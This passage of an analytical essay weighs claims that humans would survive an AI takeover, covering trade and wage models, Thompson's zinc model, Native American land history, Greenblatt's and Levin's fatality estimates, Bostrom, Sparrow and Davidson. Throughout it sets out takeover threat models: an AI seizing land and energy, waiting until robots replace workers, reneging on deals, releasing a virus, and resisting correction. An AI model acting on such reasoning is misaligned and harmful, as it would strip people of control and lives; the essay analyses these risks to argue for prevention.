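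The hotdog example also shows that seizure can yield much more than trade. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, enough to make about one more hotdog and bun. Suppose Freedonia instead seized Sylvania's kitchens and staffed them with workers as fast as its own. In the 45 hours that Sylvania had worked, they would make about 52 hotdogs with buns. If they ate as much as the Sylvanians had, 22 would be left over.

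*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes a similar calculation with energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI gains by swapping two hamburgers for a video, because it spends 10 joules instead of 20. But with the 10,000 joules the person uses to make that video, the AI could make 500.

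In that example, trade saves the AI a thousandth of what it would get by taking the energy. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, it would try to seize the energy whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. The essay puts the threshold at one in fifty thousand because it doesn't count the lost trade. The figures are invented, but the gain from seizing the energy grows relative to the gain from trade as the AI becomes more efficient.

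Powerful countries today seldom find it profitable to wipe out weaker ones and take what they have. *AGI and war* explains that this is because most of the value of production goes to people, and much less to natural resources and machines, so a conqueror who kills the population destroys most of what there is to gain. This would not hold for an AI that could do the population's work itself.

### Wages that don't cover the feed

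Yudkowsky notes that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. That assumption failed for horses, which lost most of their work to machines. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage quoted on The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, argues that there was always a wage at which all of England's horses could have kept working, but that it was too low to pay for their feed.

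Suppose a horse does $3 worth of ploughing a day and eats $4 worth of hay. The horse has a positive wage, and may even have a comparative advantage in ploughing, but its owner loses a dollar a day by keeping it.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how canals and other inventions made horses more productive for centuries. Railways took some of their work, but new tasks appeared. The number of horses collapsed only when the internal combustion engine replaced them at almost everything. As late as 1915, a booklet selling tractors still said that farmers would always have to keep some horses. Feed got cheaper, but the same essay notes that a horse's upkeep still cost more than its work was worth.

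Human wages could fall in the same way. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers what happens when AI can do any job a person can. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He argues that this is compatible with comparative advantage, which guarantees that trade is better than no trade but not that the gain is enough to live on.

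His argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ. L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows if A and K stay the same. If a is 0.6, a thousandfold increase in workers would then cut the wage to about a sixteenth.

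AI would also build factories and invent things, which would push wages back up. If capital also grew a thousandfold, and a and b added up to 1, the wage would return to its original level. But some resources, such as land, can't grow through investment. If land accounts for a tenth of production, b falls to 0.3, and multiplying both workers and capital by a thousand halves the wage. Technology would then have to double to keep wages level.

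Barnett thinks technology could win this race for many years, but not forever, because physics limits how efficient production can get. If all workers were human, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people would starve and employers would have to pay the survivors more. But if AIs could replace the workers who starved, wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

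### Ants and the cost of making deals

A common reply to the trade claim is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants would make good trading partners. They could do work that we couldn't get by killing them, such as cleaning pipes and crevices, keeping other insects off crops, and repairing things in places that people can't reach.

Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day and would work for $5 worth of sugar. Based on how fast ants strip a carcass, the colony could clear about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. People charge around $35 an hour for light cleaning. The trade doesn't happen because nobody can tell the ants what the job is or what it pays, whereas an AI could tell humans both.

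Our ability to communicate is a good answer to the idea that greater power alone makes trade pointless, and a good reason to think that the difficulty of making deals wouldn't stop a superintelligence from trading with us. But communication isn't enough to ensure trade. People communicate fairly well with dogs and horses and still own them, and slaveholders used language to give orders to the people they enslaved.

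Grace also acknowledges that although ants can do many things people can't, AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. She points out that this might happen well after AI becomes very powerful, so humans could keep some niche uses for a while.

Ants could also offer to leave our houses if we promised not to kill them. Grace thinks even a creature with no skills can be worth dealing with if it will get out of the way. Humans have less to offer here, because ants that leave a house can live in the garden, while people would have nowhere else to go if an AI wanted their planet.

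### Building a cheaper partner

Freedonia and Sylvania each have a fixed set of workers, but an AI economy can add workers by building chips. Epoch AI, which published *Economic impact of AI*, estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient open models. In September it found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

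*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, human wages in the model settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. People may keep some jobs that the economy doesn't depend on, but a job that takes a person all day and a computer a few seconds would pay the value of a few seconds of computing. Whether that wage would buy food depends on how much computing the job takes.

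In *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold, after which they suddenly collapse. He says no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It has done so in the past because the economy couldn't grow without human labour.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the $77 that stands for Earth's share of sunlight. Bernard Arnault would buy a cookie for $77 only if he wanted it and nobody else would sell him one for less. A superintelligence that could make what humans were offering would have no reason to trade sunlight for it.

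### Living on property instead of wages

Barnett thinks people could avoid starving by living on dividends, pensions or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply while wages collapse. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive most of its welfare benefits while migrants do the rest of the work.

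Qatar's citizens can live this way because their government makes the laws and controls the army. After an AI takeover, the AIs doing the work would control both. The comparison reasonably describes a future in which AIs do almost everything and still respect human property, but a takeover would end that arrangement.

Barnett has also argued on social media that an AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably prefer a negotiated settlement to war, because war destroys resources that both sides could have used. An AI that can earn and spend money can get much of what it wants legally, and an attempt to seize power might fail. The argument is strong for an AI that could lose a conflict with humans.

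An AI has no selfish reason to concede more in a negotiation than it would lose by fighting, which limits what humans can expect to get. It would lose a great deal by fighting while people can still shut down its data centres. Once it had its own factories and power stations, it might lose very little, and it could reopen any deal it had made when it was weaker.

Economists call this a commitment problem, a standard explanation for why wars happen even though both sides would do better with a settlement. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI, even AI with only roughly human abilities. It argues that the two sides are also especially likely to misjudge each other's strength, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do.

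### A model in which the AI doesn't want to kill its source of zinc

Thompson offers a mathematical version of the trade claim that covers an AI too strong for humans to punish. In the model, the AI wants zinc, which humans produce. It can steal everything at once, or take part of their output each period and leave them enough to keep working.

Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything, T what it gets per period by taking part in trade, and s what it gets in each period after a total theft, when humans have less reason to produce. We assume S > T > s. The AI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the AI values zinc in the next period 90% as much as zinc now.

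Taking part forever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI. Stealing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). So the AI prefers to take part when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI holds back when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be much more patient than that, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

The same formula applies when AIs compete, with s as what an AI gets after some of its humans flee to a rival. In another scenario, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so humans produce just enough zinc for themselves until the AI pays in advance. The AI pays if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson's three conditions for the worst outcome (no punishment, no escape and no patience) come from these scenarios.

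In the two scenarios that use the formula, the AI never trades. Thompson calls what it takes a tax, and humans get nothing in return. He also considers slavery, and argues that a patient AI would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive.

In the model, the AI cannot replace human workers. Thompson defends this in a footnote, arguing from comparative advantage that the AI would leave zinc production to humans even if it were better at it, and use its processing power for interstellar engineering or nanomachines instead. But a superintelligence could build simple machines to make zinc, which would take very little of its processing power. Adding this option to the model changes most of the results.

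| Situation | Why the AI holds back | What humans get | If machines can replace human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | Punishment would leave it worse off than trade | Payment | No change, for as long as humans can punish it |
| Humans can flee to a rival AI | It would lose their output | Whatever the AI leaves them | The rival has no use for them either, unless it happens to be kind |
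| One AI rules everyone | Ruined people produce less | Whatever the AI leaves them, with no way out | The AI can do without their output |
| The AI has one chance to take | People produce little until it pays | Payment in advance | The AI doesn't need what they are holding back |

R is what the AI gets per period by running machines on the land and energy that humans used, and C is the one-off cost of building the machines. Stealing everything and replacing the humans is worth S − C + δR/(1 − δ). With S still at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, and with R at 60 and C at 500, the AI replaces humans if δ is above about 0.96, taxes them if δ is between two-thirds and 0.96, and steals everything without building the machines if δ is below two-thirds. In Thompson's model, a more patient AI is always safer for humans. Here, a very patient AI is dangerous again because it gives more weight to the later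 gains that repay the cost of the machines.

If the machines cost nothing, the AI replaces humans whenever R is at least as large as T, however patient the AI is. T is only what humans hand over after feeding and housing themselves, so the machines can produce less than humans do and still replace them.

When workers are replaceable, the ability to punish the AI is the only one of Thompson's three conditions that matters much. Humans are safe from total theft while they have that ability, but once they lose it, the AI's patience and the existence of rivals offer little protection.

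Thompson's idea for dealing with an AI that wants nothing from humans has a similar weakness. Such an AI might still harm people through side effects such as pollution, and he suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. That would work only if they had something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

### Europeans did trade with Native Americans

Europeans traded with Native Americans on a large scale for centuries and took their land anyway. People who reject the trade claim sometimes say, incorrectly, that Europeans just took the land and didn't trade.

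The fur trade grew out of early contact between Native Americans and European fishermen off Newfoundland. Carlos and Lewis describe how it came to supply beaver wool for felt hats, which were fashionable across Europe. French and English companies competed for the pelts, whose price in Britain rose from 5–5.5 shillings in the 1710s to over 12 shillings by the middle of the century.

Native traders bargained effectively for guns, kettles, blankets and luxuries, and according to Carlos and Lewis, in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, they had a higher standard of living than most workers in Europe. This is good evidence for one part of the trade claim, that a group with less military technology can prosper for generations when it has something that several richer buyers want.

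The good terms did not last. Hunters depleted the beaver around some of the main trading posts. At Fort Albany, near Hudson Bay, traders brought in an average of about 19,000 skins a year in the first two decades of the eighteenth century but only 3,600 in 1770. In 1821 the two main rival companies in the north merged, which left Native traders there with one buyer until the late 1840s. Silk also replaced beaver in fashionable men's hats.

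Further south, the United States used trade to acquire land. In *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, a private 1803 letter to the governor of the Indiana Territory, Jefferson wrote that the government would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at its trading houses, because they became willing to give up land when they couldn't pay. The trading houses would sell at cost to drive private traders out of business. Jefferson also wanted to cultivate the tribes' affection, but added that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them".

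Most land disputes in this period ended in treaties rather than battles. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* summarises a 1994 article by Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, who found that this changed after about 1830 as the frontier moved west. According to The American Conservative, they argued that each side compared what it would lose by fighting with what it would lose by negotiating. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that settlers came to have less to lose by fighting, partly because they could call on a standing army after the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, they had often had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias.

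Thompson cites Anderson and McChesney's article as an example of cooperation without a state to enforce it. But in their account, the cooperation lasted only until one side could fight with little loss to itself. A superintelligence would be in that position from the start.

Native Americans eventually lost almost all of their land. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared the historical and present-day territories of tribes in the contiguous United States. They found that the total area had fallen by 98.9%, or by 93.9% when they counted overlapping territories only once. About 42% of the historical tribes now have no land recognised by the federal or a state government.

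Native Americans survived, so this history doesn't show that a stronger party always exterminates a weaker one. But the settlers were human, some of them objected to what was happening, and they couldn't manufacture workers. Trade was good when Native Americans had rival buyers and a product that Europeans couldn't get as easily elsewhere. Humans would have neither advantage with a superintelligence that could make whatever humans make.

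### How long trade could protect people

Trade is most useful while humans can still punish an AI or shut it down. The AI then has good reason to work for what it wants rather than take it, and laws that let it own property might give it more to lose. Such laws could help prevent a takeover, but they give little reassurance about how humans would fare after one.

After a takeover, trade might keep people alive until the AI had built enough robots to replace them in mines, power stations and chip factories. That might not take long, since the AI would have a strong reason to hurry. An AI that was good at planning might also wait to take over until it no longer needed human workers.

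Humans might still have something to sell that no machine could copy. Some people pay more for furniture because a person made it by hand, and an AI could value human work for a similar reason. But the AI would have to care whether a human did the work, which makes the trade claim another version of the claim that AI would be fond of us.

So trade gives some support to the first step of the reassuring argument, that a superintelligence would spare us, but only for a limited time. It gives very little support to the second step, that life would be acceptable, because Thompson's AI might tax or enslave people. It doesn't support the last step, that prevention matters less, because humans get good terms only while they have the power that a takeover would remove. Anyone who makes the trade claim should be able to say what humans would sell to a superintelligence, why it couldn't make that more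 cheaply itself, and what would stop it from taking the land and energy humans used.

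## Working out how much risk remains if humans would survive

Claims that humans would survive change estimates of the risk from AI, though usually by less than the people who make them suggest. The size of the change depends on the chance of an AI takeover, the chance of extinction if a takeover happens, and how bad disempowerment would be for survivors. A single P(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to disaster, combines all three.

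### Splitting one number into three

Call the chance of a takeover T and the chance of extinction given a takeover E. Let d stand for how bad disempowerment is, on a scale where 0 is as good as keeping control and 1 is as bad as extinction. If certain extinction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from takeover is

T × [E + (1 − E) × d].

A survival claim concerns E, the probability that a takeover would kill everyone. It doesn't change T, the probability of a takeover, or d, how bad disempowerment would be relative to extinction. Compared with the belief that a takeover kills everyone, it reduces the expected loss by a fraction (1 − E)(1 − d). For someone who thinks disempowerment would be as bad as extinction, that reduction is zero even if survival is certain. The formula ignores deaths short of extinction. It also covers only takeover, so a survival claim doesn't reduce the danger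 from wars or terrorist attacks that people carry out with AI's help.

Splitting a risk into stages can also make it look too small. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger who divided the argument for AI doom into five stages, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get a low number. Even if each of the five stages had a 90% probability, the product would be only 59%.

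Multiplying is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened, which is easy to forget when estimating E. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would care enough about people to spare them, and that caring AIs take over 10% of the time and indifferent ones 30% of the time. The overall chance of a takeover is then 20%, but caring AIs carry out only a quarter of the takeovers, so the chance that a superintelligence in charge would spare people is 25%, not 50%.

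### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 50% of living people would be killed in expectation. The 50% is an average over futures that range from hardly anyone dying to everyone dying. He counted people as dead if an AI changed them into someone very different without their informed consent, or uploaded them when they would object even after reflection. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

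He considered three ways a takeover could kill people. An AI might kill people to gain or keep power. Its factories and power plants might make Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Or training might have given it a desire about humans that it could satisfy only by killing them or altering them beyond recognition.

| Cause of death | How many people it kills | Chance that it causes extinction |
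|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction die | 15% |
| A desire to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people in expectation, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 22% if they are independent, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly another 25%, so overall he expects about 50% of people to die.

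The largest number in the table comes from several guesses. Greenblatt thought there was an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, which might be enough because sparing people would take so little of their resources. He gave a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about 70%, and he raised this to 75% because some AIs might have a strong motive or might not want to expand quickly.

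In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60% of his 85% confidence to trade and 40% to the AIs' own preferences. By trade, he meant that another civilisation that cared about humans might reward an AI for sparing them. This could happen after the two met in space or through an "acausal" bargain, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. One critic replied that such civilisations might want many different things, including a frozen copy of humanity or a well-run zoo, so people might not get the lives they would choose.

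This matters to anyone who cites Greenblatt in support of the pet, reserve and parental claims, because those claims depend on the AI's own preferences. Without trade, and with only the 35% chance he later gave to the AI caring enough, the same arithmetic gives about a 70% chance that industrial expansion kills most people. One reader of the post on Redwood Research's site put the chance that AIs would care even a little, with trade included, at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% gives an 88% chance that expansion kills most people.

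In a later comment, Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to about 35%, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction from 15% to about 25%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. He did not recalculate the totals, but applying his method to the new figures gives about a one in three chance of extinction from all causes and an expected death toll of about 55% of people.

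### Why others expect more deaths

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a much higher estimate in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give no exact number, but a page on the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The warning would still have been right if a brilliant doctor saved the friend but left them paralysed. With this comparison they claim both that survival is very unlikely and that most kinds of survival would be terrible. Greenblatt disputes the first claim but largely accepts that a takeover would make the future much worse.

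In a 2026 response to Greenblatt on LessWrong, posted in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. Levin's main argument is that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. People who saw that an AI's factories were about to boil the oceans would fight back desperately, and would either stop the AI early or give it reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids can also hold deaths down for a long time and then fail all at once. Levin points to airline accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

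Levin has another reason for doubting that an AI would calculate how few resources sparing people would take. When current AI systems defy humans, they are often hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, and a superintelligence might be just as irrational.

This is a good case against expecting half of humanity to die, but it is less helpful for deciding between the extremes. A superintelligence could choose how many people to spare, whereas an aircraft's speed and angle at impact aren't chosen to spare a particular number of passengers. The 89% also depends on how Levin sorts the outcomes. Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the 8% kills half of people on average, expected deaths are 33%, and dividing by 37% gives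 89%, with none of the 63% counted as takeovers. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed no one, the result would be about 70%.

Greenblatt and his readers also disagreed about whether an AI would need to kill people to take over. Greenblatt noted that human coups usually kill a small share of a country's people, often because bloodshed would make the coup harder. His critics answered that coup leaders want a population to govern and trade with, which an AI wouldn't need. One thought an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have good reason to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. Another suggested an AI could set off a nuclear war, though Greenblatt guessed this would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

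He also argued that an AI gaining power gradually might never benefit from mass killing, since killing early would provoke a stronger response and killing late would be unnecessary. The dispute is partly about how strong the AI is when it acts. A vastly superior AI could safely leave people alive while it took over, but people would pose more of a threat to one that was only slightly ahead.

### A 20% chance of takeover

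For illustration, someone might think there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Multiplying that by each view of what happens next gives the following risks.

| View of what follows a takeover | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths, as a share of humanity | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Greenblatt's original figures | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Greenblatt's revision, carried through | 6% | 11% | 20% |
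| Levin | 16%, including a few survivors in a zoo | 18% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If this person had believed that a takeover would kill everyone and then adopted Greenblatt's original figures, their estimate of the chance of extinction would fall by three-quarters and their estimate of expected deaths by half. That would still leave a 5% chance of extinction and expected deaths of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The chance of losing control is 20% in every row.

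The remaining expected loss depends on d. With E at 25%, the loss is 5% if disempowerment is as good as keeping control, 12.5% if it is half as bad as extinction, and 18.5% if it is nine-tenths as bad. The last figure is close to the 20% that results from assuming everyone dies. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether the survival claim is good news.

### What a low P(doom) can leave out

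Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, developed the idea of an existential catastrophe from risks to individuals. A stolen car is "endurable", because its owner can recover. A fatal crash is "terminal", and so is a life sentence in prison, although the prisoner remains alive. For a whole people, Bostrom's terminal examples are genocide and permanent enslavement. An existential risk is a terminal risk to all of humanity, which includes permanent and drastic losses as well as extinction.

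A catastrophe must be permanent to count as existential. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime that ruled for a decade as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. A much gentler regime might still qualify if nobody could ever remove it.

He sorted existential disasters into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, such as a superintelligence turning the solar system into a calculating machine to solve a mathematical problem it was given. "Crunches" leave humans alive but permanently stop them from developing into something more advanced. In "shrieks", civilisation reaches an advanced stage, but only a very narrow version of what was possible and desirable. In "whimpers", an advanced civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value. If an AI kept humans in a reserve, that would be a crunch.

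In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) pointed out that people who talk about doom often mean only the most extreme outcomes. A future in which humans keep the solar system while AIs take the rest of the 4 billion galaxies within reach might not sound like doom, but Nesov counts it as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Someone could therefore consistently put P(doom) at 20% and the chance of existential catastrophe at 90–98%.

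The title refers to a way of arguing named after a type of medieval castle. The bailey is the attractive but exposed ground a speaker wants to hold, and the motte is the easily defended tower they retreat to under attack. Here the bailey is the claim that AI is unlikely to ruin humanity's future, and the motte is the claim that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. For example, someone might give a 95% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of extinction if it happens. They could truthfully report a P(doom) of 19%, meaning extinction, while believing that humans will almost certainly lose control for good.

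Some readers objected that most people don't count lost galaxies as a disaster, because they judge the future against their present lives, and nobody has a galaxy now or expects to get one. The word "existential" also suggests a threat to existence, so a listener may feel misled to learn that existential risk includes a future in which billions of people live well. A defender of this definition can reply that those galaxies are still within humanity's reach, and that giving them up is a choice about everyone who might have lived there. This reply will mostly persuade people who care strongly about future generations.

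The objection works against concern about losing the galaxies, but it doesn't show that disempowerment is harmless. In many countries people can vote out a government, and even where they can't, rulers die and regimes fall. An AI that held all power permanently would take the possibility of such change away from people who have it now. Someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies can still care about that, so it helps to ask about the two losses separately.

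### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that life under a superintelligence would be disastrous for humans however kind it was. He relied on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, and particularly on the work of Philip Pettit. On this view, you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you whenever they like. Pettit calls that power domination, and a master who has it dominates you even if he never uses it.

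Minsky's comparison of humans to pets helps explain why Sparrow finds kindness insufficient. A dog has the run of the house only because its owner allows it, and the owner can change the rules at any time. People at an AI's mercy would have reason to please it, in case it changed its mind. Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, and Sparrow thinks nobody could relate to a superintelligence that way.

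One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only for our own good. Sparrow answered that this also describes a benevolent dictator. A better reply is that the AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a good government does. But Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. A superintelligence could defeat any such attempt.

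Sparrow's hardest case is an AI that would never want to act against human interests. He admitted that this case strains ordinary ideas of freedom, but held that people would still be under the AI's power if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. An AI might escape the objection only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm people, and he doubted that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence. Making its goals permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

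Sparrow concluded that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to pursue AI research at all. His argument therefore applies equally to misaligned AI and to a handover, in which people deliberately give control to an AI they believe is benevolent.

How much this adds to d depends on how much someone values freedom relative to comfort and safety. A person who cares mainly about being healthy and happy might gladly accept a perfect master. Many people have little power to challenge their governments or employers, so by Sparrow's standard they are already unfree and would lose less than citizens of a working democracy. But subjects of human rulers have often managed to change their situation, and these people would permanently lose that possibility.

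### Comparing AI rulers with human ones

People who think AI rule could be better than human rule often compare it with something worse than democracy. In a January 2025 essay, Tom Davidson compared a misaligned AI that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, republished the essay as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

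He first compared the typical human with the typical AI. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely and reward it for being honest and kind. He found current models nicer than most people, and he expected a future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

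But AIs that seize the world, like humans who do, are not a random sample. Davidson acknowledged that a takeover would be evidence that training had failed, but he thought it would mainly show a failure of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The AI might still have learned good values, without any reluctance to pursue them by force. In the earlier example, if caring AIs took over as often as indifferent ones, a takeover would not lower the 50% chance that the AI in charge was kind.

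He thought the people most likely to seize the world would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he considered less likely in an AI, and they would be more likely to make enormous mistakes. He acknowledged that a dictator with unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat people. Overall, he leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

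Davidson also gave the best reason for doubting his conclusion. Training was shifting away from conversations, where people reward kindness, and towards automated tasks such as coding, which reward success. An AI trained mostly on such tasks might care about using resources well, finishing on schedule and avoiding anything its task didn't require. If it took over, it might use the future for something worthless to humans. In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter complained that readers were treating "might be worse" in the title as "will be worse". The commenter also recalled that people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

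Even if Davidson is right, his comparison doesn't make an AI takeover acceptable. It ranks two disasters, and someone who can prevent both doesn't need to choose between them. The comparison matters when an action lowers one risk but raises the other, such as putting all advanced AI under the control of a few officials to stop it from escaping. Someone who cites Davidson to show that AI should replace elected governments is attributing to him an argument he didn't make.

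### When the number of deaths should change what people do

Greenblatt claimed in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that moderate disagreements about deaths shouldn't much change what people do, because humans would lose control either way and the long-term future would probably be much worse. He thought this held "on typical worldviews" even if one person expected 25% of people to die in a takeover and another expected 90%, or if one put the chance of extinction at 10% and the other at 90%. Levin agrees, despite giving a much higher estimate of deaths.

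The claim holds for people who care most about the long-term future, because they lose nearly all of it even if a few billion humans survive on Earth, and for people who agree with Sparrow, because surviving under an AI's power would still be domination. It is also reasonable for someone who wouldn't accept a 5% chance of extinction in exchange for anything AI offers. One of Greenblatt's readers wrote that even his optimistic assumptions left an unacceptably high risk of very bad outcomes.

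The difference between Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates matters to people who care mainly about whether they and others now alive go on living, though both men think it shouldn't matter much. Suppose AI could cure most diseases, and waiting for safer AI would lower the chance of a takeover from 20% to 5%, but a particular old person has a 10% chance of dying of such a disease during the wait. If a takeover would kill 50% of people in expectation, as Greenblatt estimates, going ahead gives this person a 10% chance of dying, while waiting gives about 12%. With Levin's estimate of 89%, going ahead gives about 18% and waiting about 14%. The person should prefer to go ahead on Greenblatt's figures and to wait on Levin's.

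These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out everyone else, including people not yet born. A young, healthy person would have far less to lose by waiting, and would do better to wait on either estimate. But many people give special weight to their own lives and their families', so E is one of the most important numbers in the debate for them.

The claim also fails for someone who cares most about the human species surviving, whoever is in charge. If the chance of takeover is 20%, raising E, the chance of extinction given takeover, from 10% to 90% raises the overall chance of extinction from 2% to 18%. That could change how this person ranks AI against engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

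Some fates might be worse than death. Greenblatt mentioned that an AI might threaten to harm humans to extract something from whoever cared about them, and he thought such motives unlikely but possible. For anyone who expects survivors to suffer badly enough, d is greater than 1 and the fraction (1 − E)(1 − d) is negative. A convincing argument that an AI would keep humans alive should then make that person more worried about a takeover.

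## Checking the claim that AI takeover is inevitable

The claim that humans would survive an AI takeover doesn't imply that a takeover is more or less likely. Saying that a takeover is inevitable means that its chance is at or near 100% and that nobody can lower it. Someone who believes this will see little use in trying to prevent a takeover, however bad they expect it to be.

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo reports hearing a version of this claim from a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected an AI to rule humanity permanently, and hoped it would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but saw no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He said it was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

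### Three claims that travel together

A listener could take any of these claims from the employee's remark:

- Someone will build superintelligence.
- Humans will then lose control.
- Nothing people do now can make that loss better or worse.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. To show that someone will build superintelligence, a speaker has to show that it is possible and that nobody with the power to stop it will do so. The evidence that it is possible has become strong. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. But a proof in number theory doesn't help predict what governments will do. The claim also needs a date, because "someone will build it eventually" allows for a delay of fifty years.

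To show that humans will lose control, a speaker has to show that no way of giving a superintelligence good goals, or of limiting it, will work in time. In *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Lily Davis argues that a superintelligence will, by definition, act in ways that humans can't conceive of, let alone counter in advance, so there is probably nothing anyone can do to ensure that its creation goes well. This is a good reason to think that people would lose a fight with a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that there has to be a fight, since developers choose how to train the system before it is superintelligent. Even if they can't ensure a good result, they may still be able to make one more likely, just as maintenance prevents plane crashes even though airlines can't ensure that a flight lands safely.

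The last claim requires evidence that all ways of losing control are about equally bad, or that nothing done now affects which one happens. Teslo's laboratory employee evidently believes neither, since he ranks rule by a benevolent AI far above extinction. If the AI's character matters that much, so does work on AIs' goals. People seldom say that present action is useless, but a listener who loses interest after hearing "we cannot stop it" has assumed that it is.

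Even a very high probability of AI takeover leaves room for prevention. Suppose there is a 95% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance that humans then lose control. The chance of losing control by that route is about 85%. The value of prevention depends on how much it lowers that chance, and lowering it from 85% to 80% does as much good as lowering it from 10% to 5%. If a takeover would kill half of humanity in expectation, as Greenblatt estimated, either reduction would save 200 million lives in expectation.

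### Welcoming a successor

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that machines will end up running companies and governments the "silent consensus" of the AI industry. He told a Harvard audience in October that people hold this view because they share an intuition that the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball detests both the consensus and the sense of inevitability.

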